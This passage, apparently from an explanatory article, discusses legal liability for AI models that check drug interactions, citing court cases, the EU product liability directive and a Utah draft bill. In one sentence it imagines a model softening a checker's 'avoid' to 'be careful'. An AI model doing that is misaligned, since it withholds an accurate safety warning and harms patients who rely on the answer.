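Adding a checker can create liability too. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a Michigan man who took the antidepressant Parnate had a stroke after his pharmacy also gave him a cold medicine that interacts with it. The pharmacy had advertised a computer system that checked for harmful interactions. The appeals court held that by installing and promoting the system, the pharmacy had voluntarily taken on a duty to use it with reasonable care. A chat company that advertised interaction checks could face the same argument if its software misread a drug name or the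 checking service was down.

Of the three designs, a required lookup may leave the most damaging evidence. If the checker returned "avoid" and the model softened it to "be careful", a plaintiff could use the log to prove that the company had the right answer and didn't pass it on. If an optional lookup never ran, the plaintiff would have to argue that it should have. A binding gate avoids both problems but exposes the company to claims from people who followed a wrong or incomplete instruction, for example by stopping warfarin.

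The suits also raise the question of whether an assistant's answer is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate a poisonous mushroom. The court said product liability law covers objects, not the ideas in a book. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A severity grade from a checker seems closer to a chart than to a book, while a long reply that discusses the options is somewhere between the two.

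A new EU directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, so it could be easier to sue over an assistant that lacked a required medical device assessment.

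Responsibility is clearer when a professional uses the assistant. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the record and deciding on care. A patient at home has no clinician in that role. Tanatarova reports that Utah is considering a draft bill that would establish who, including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations, can be held responsible when AI used in medical care harms a patient. But a bill about medical care may not cover a person who asks a general assistant about two drugs without speaking to a doctor.
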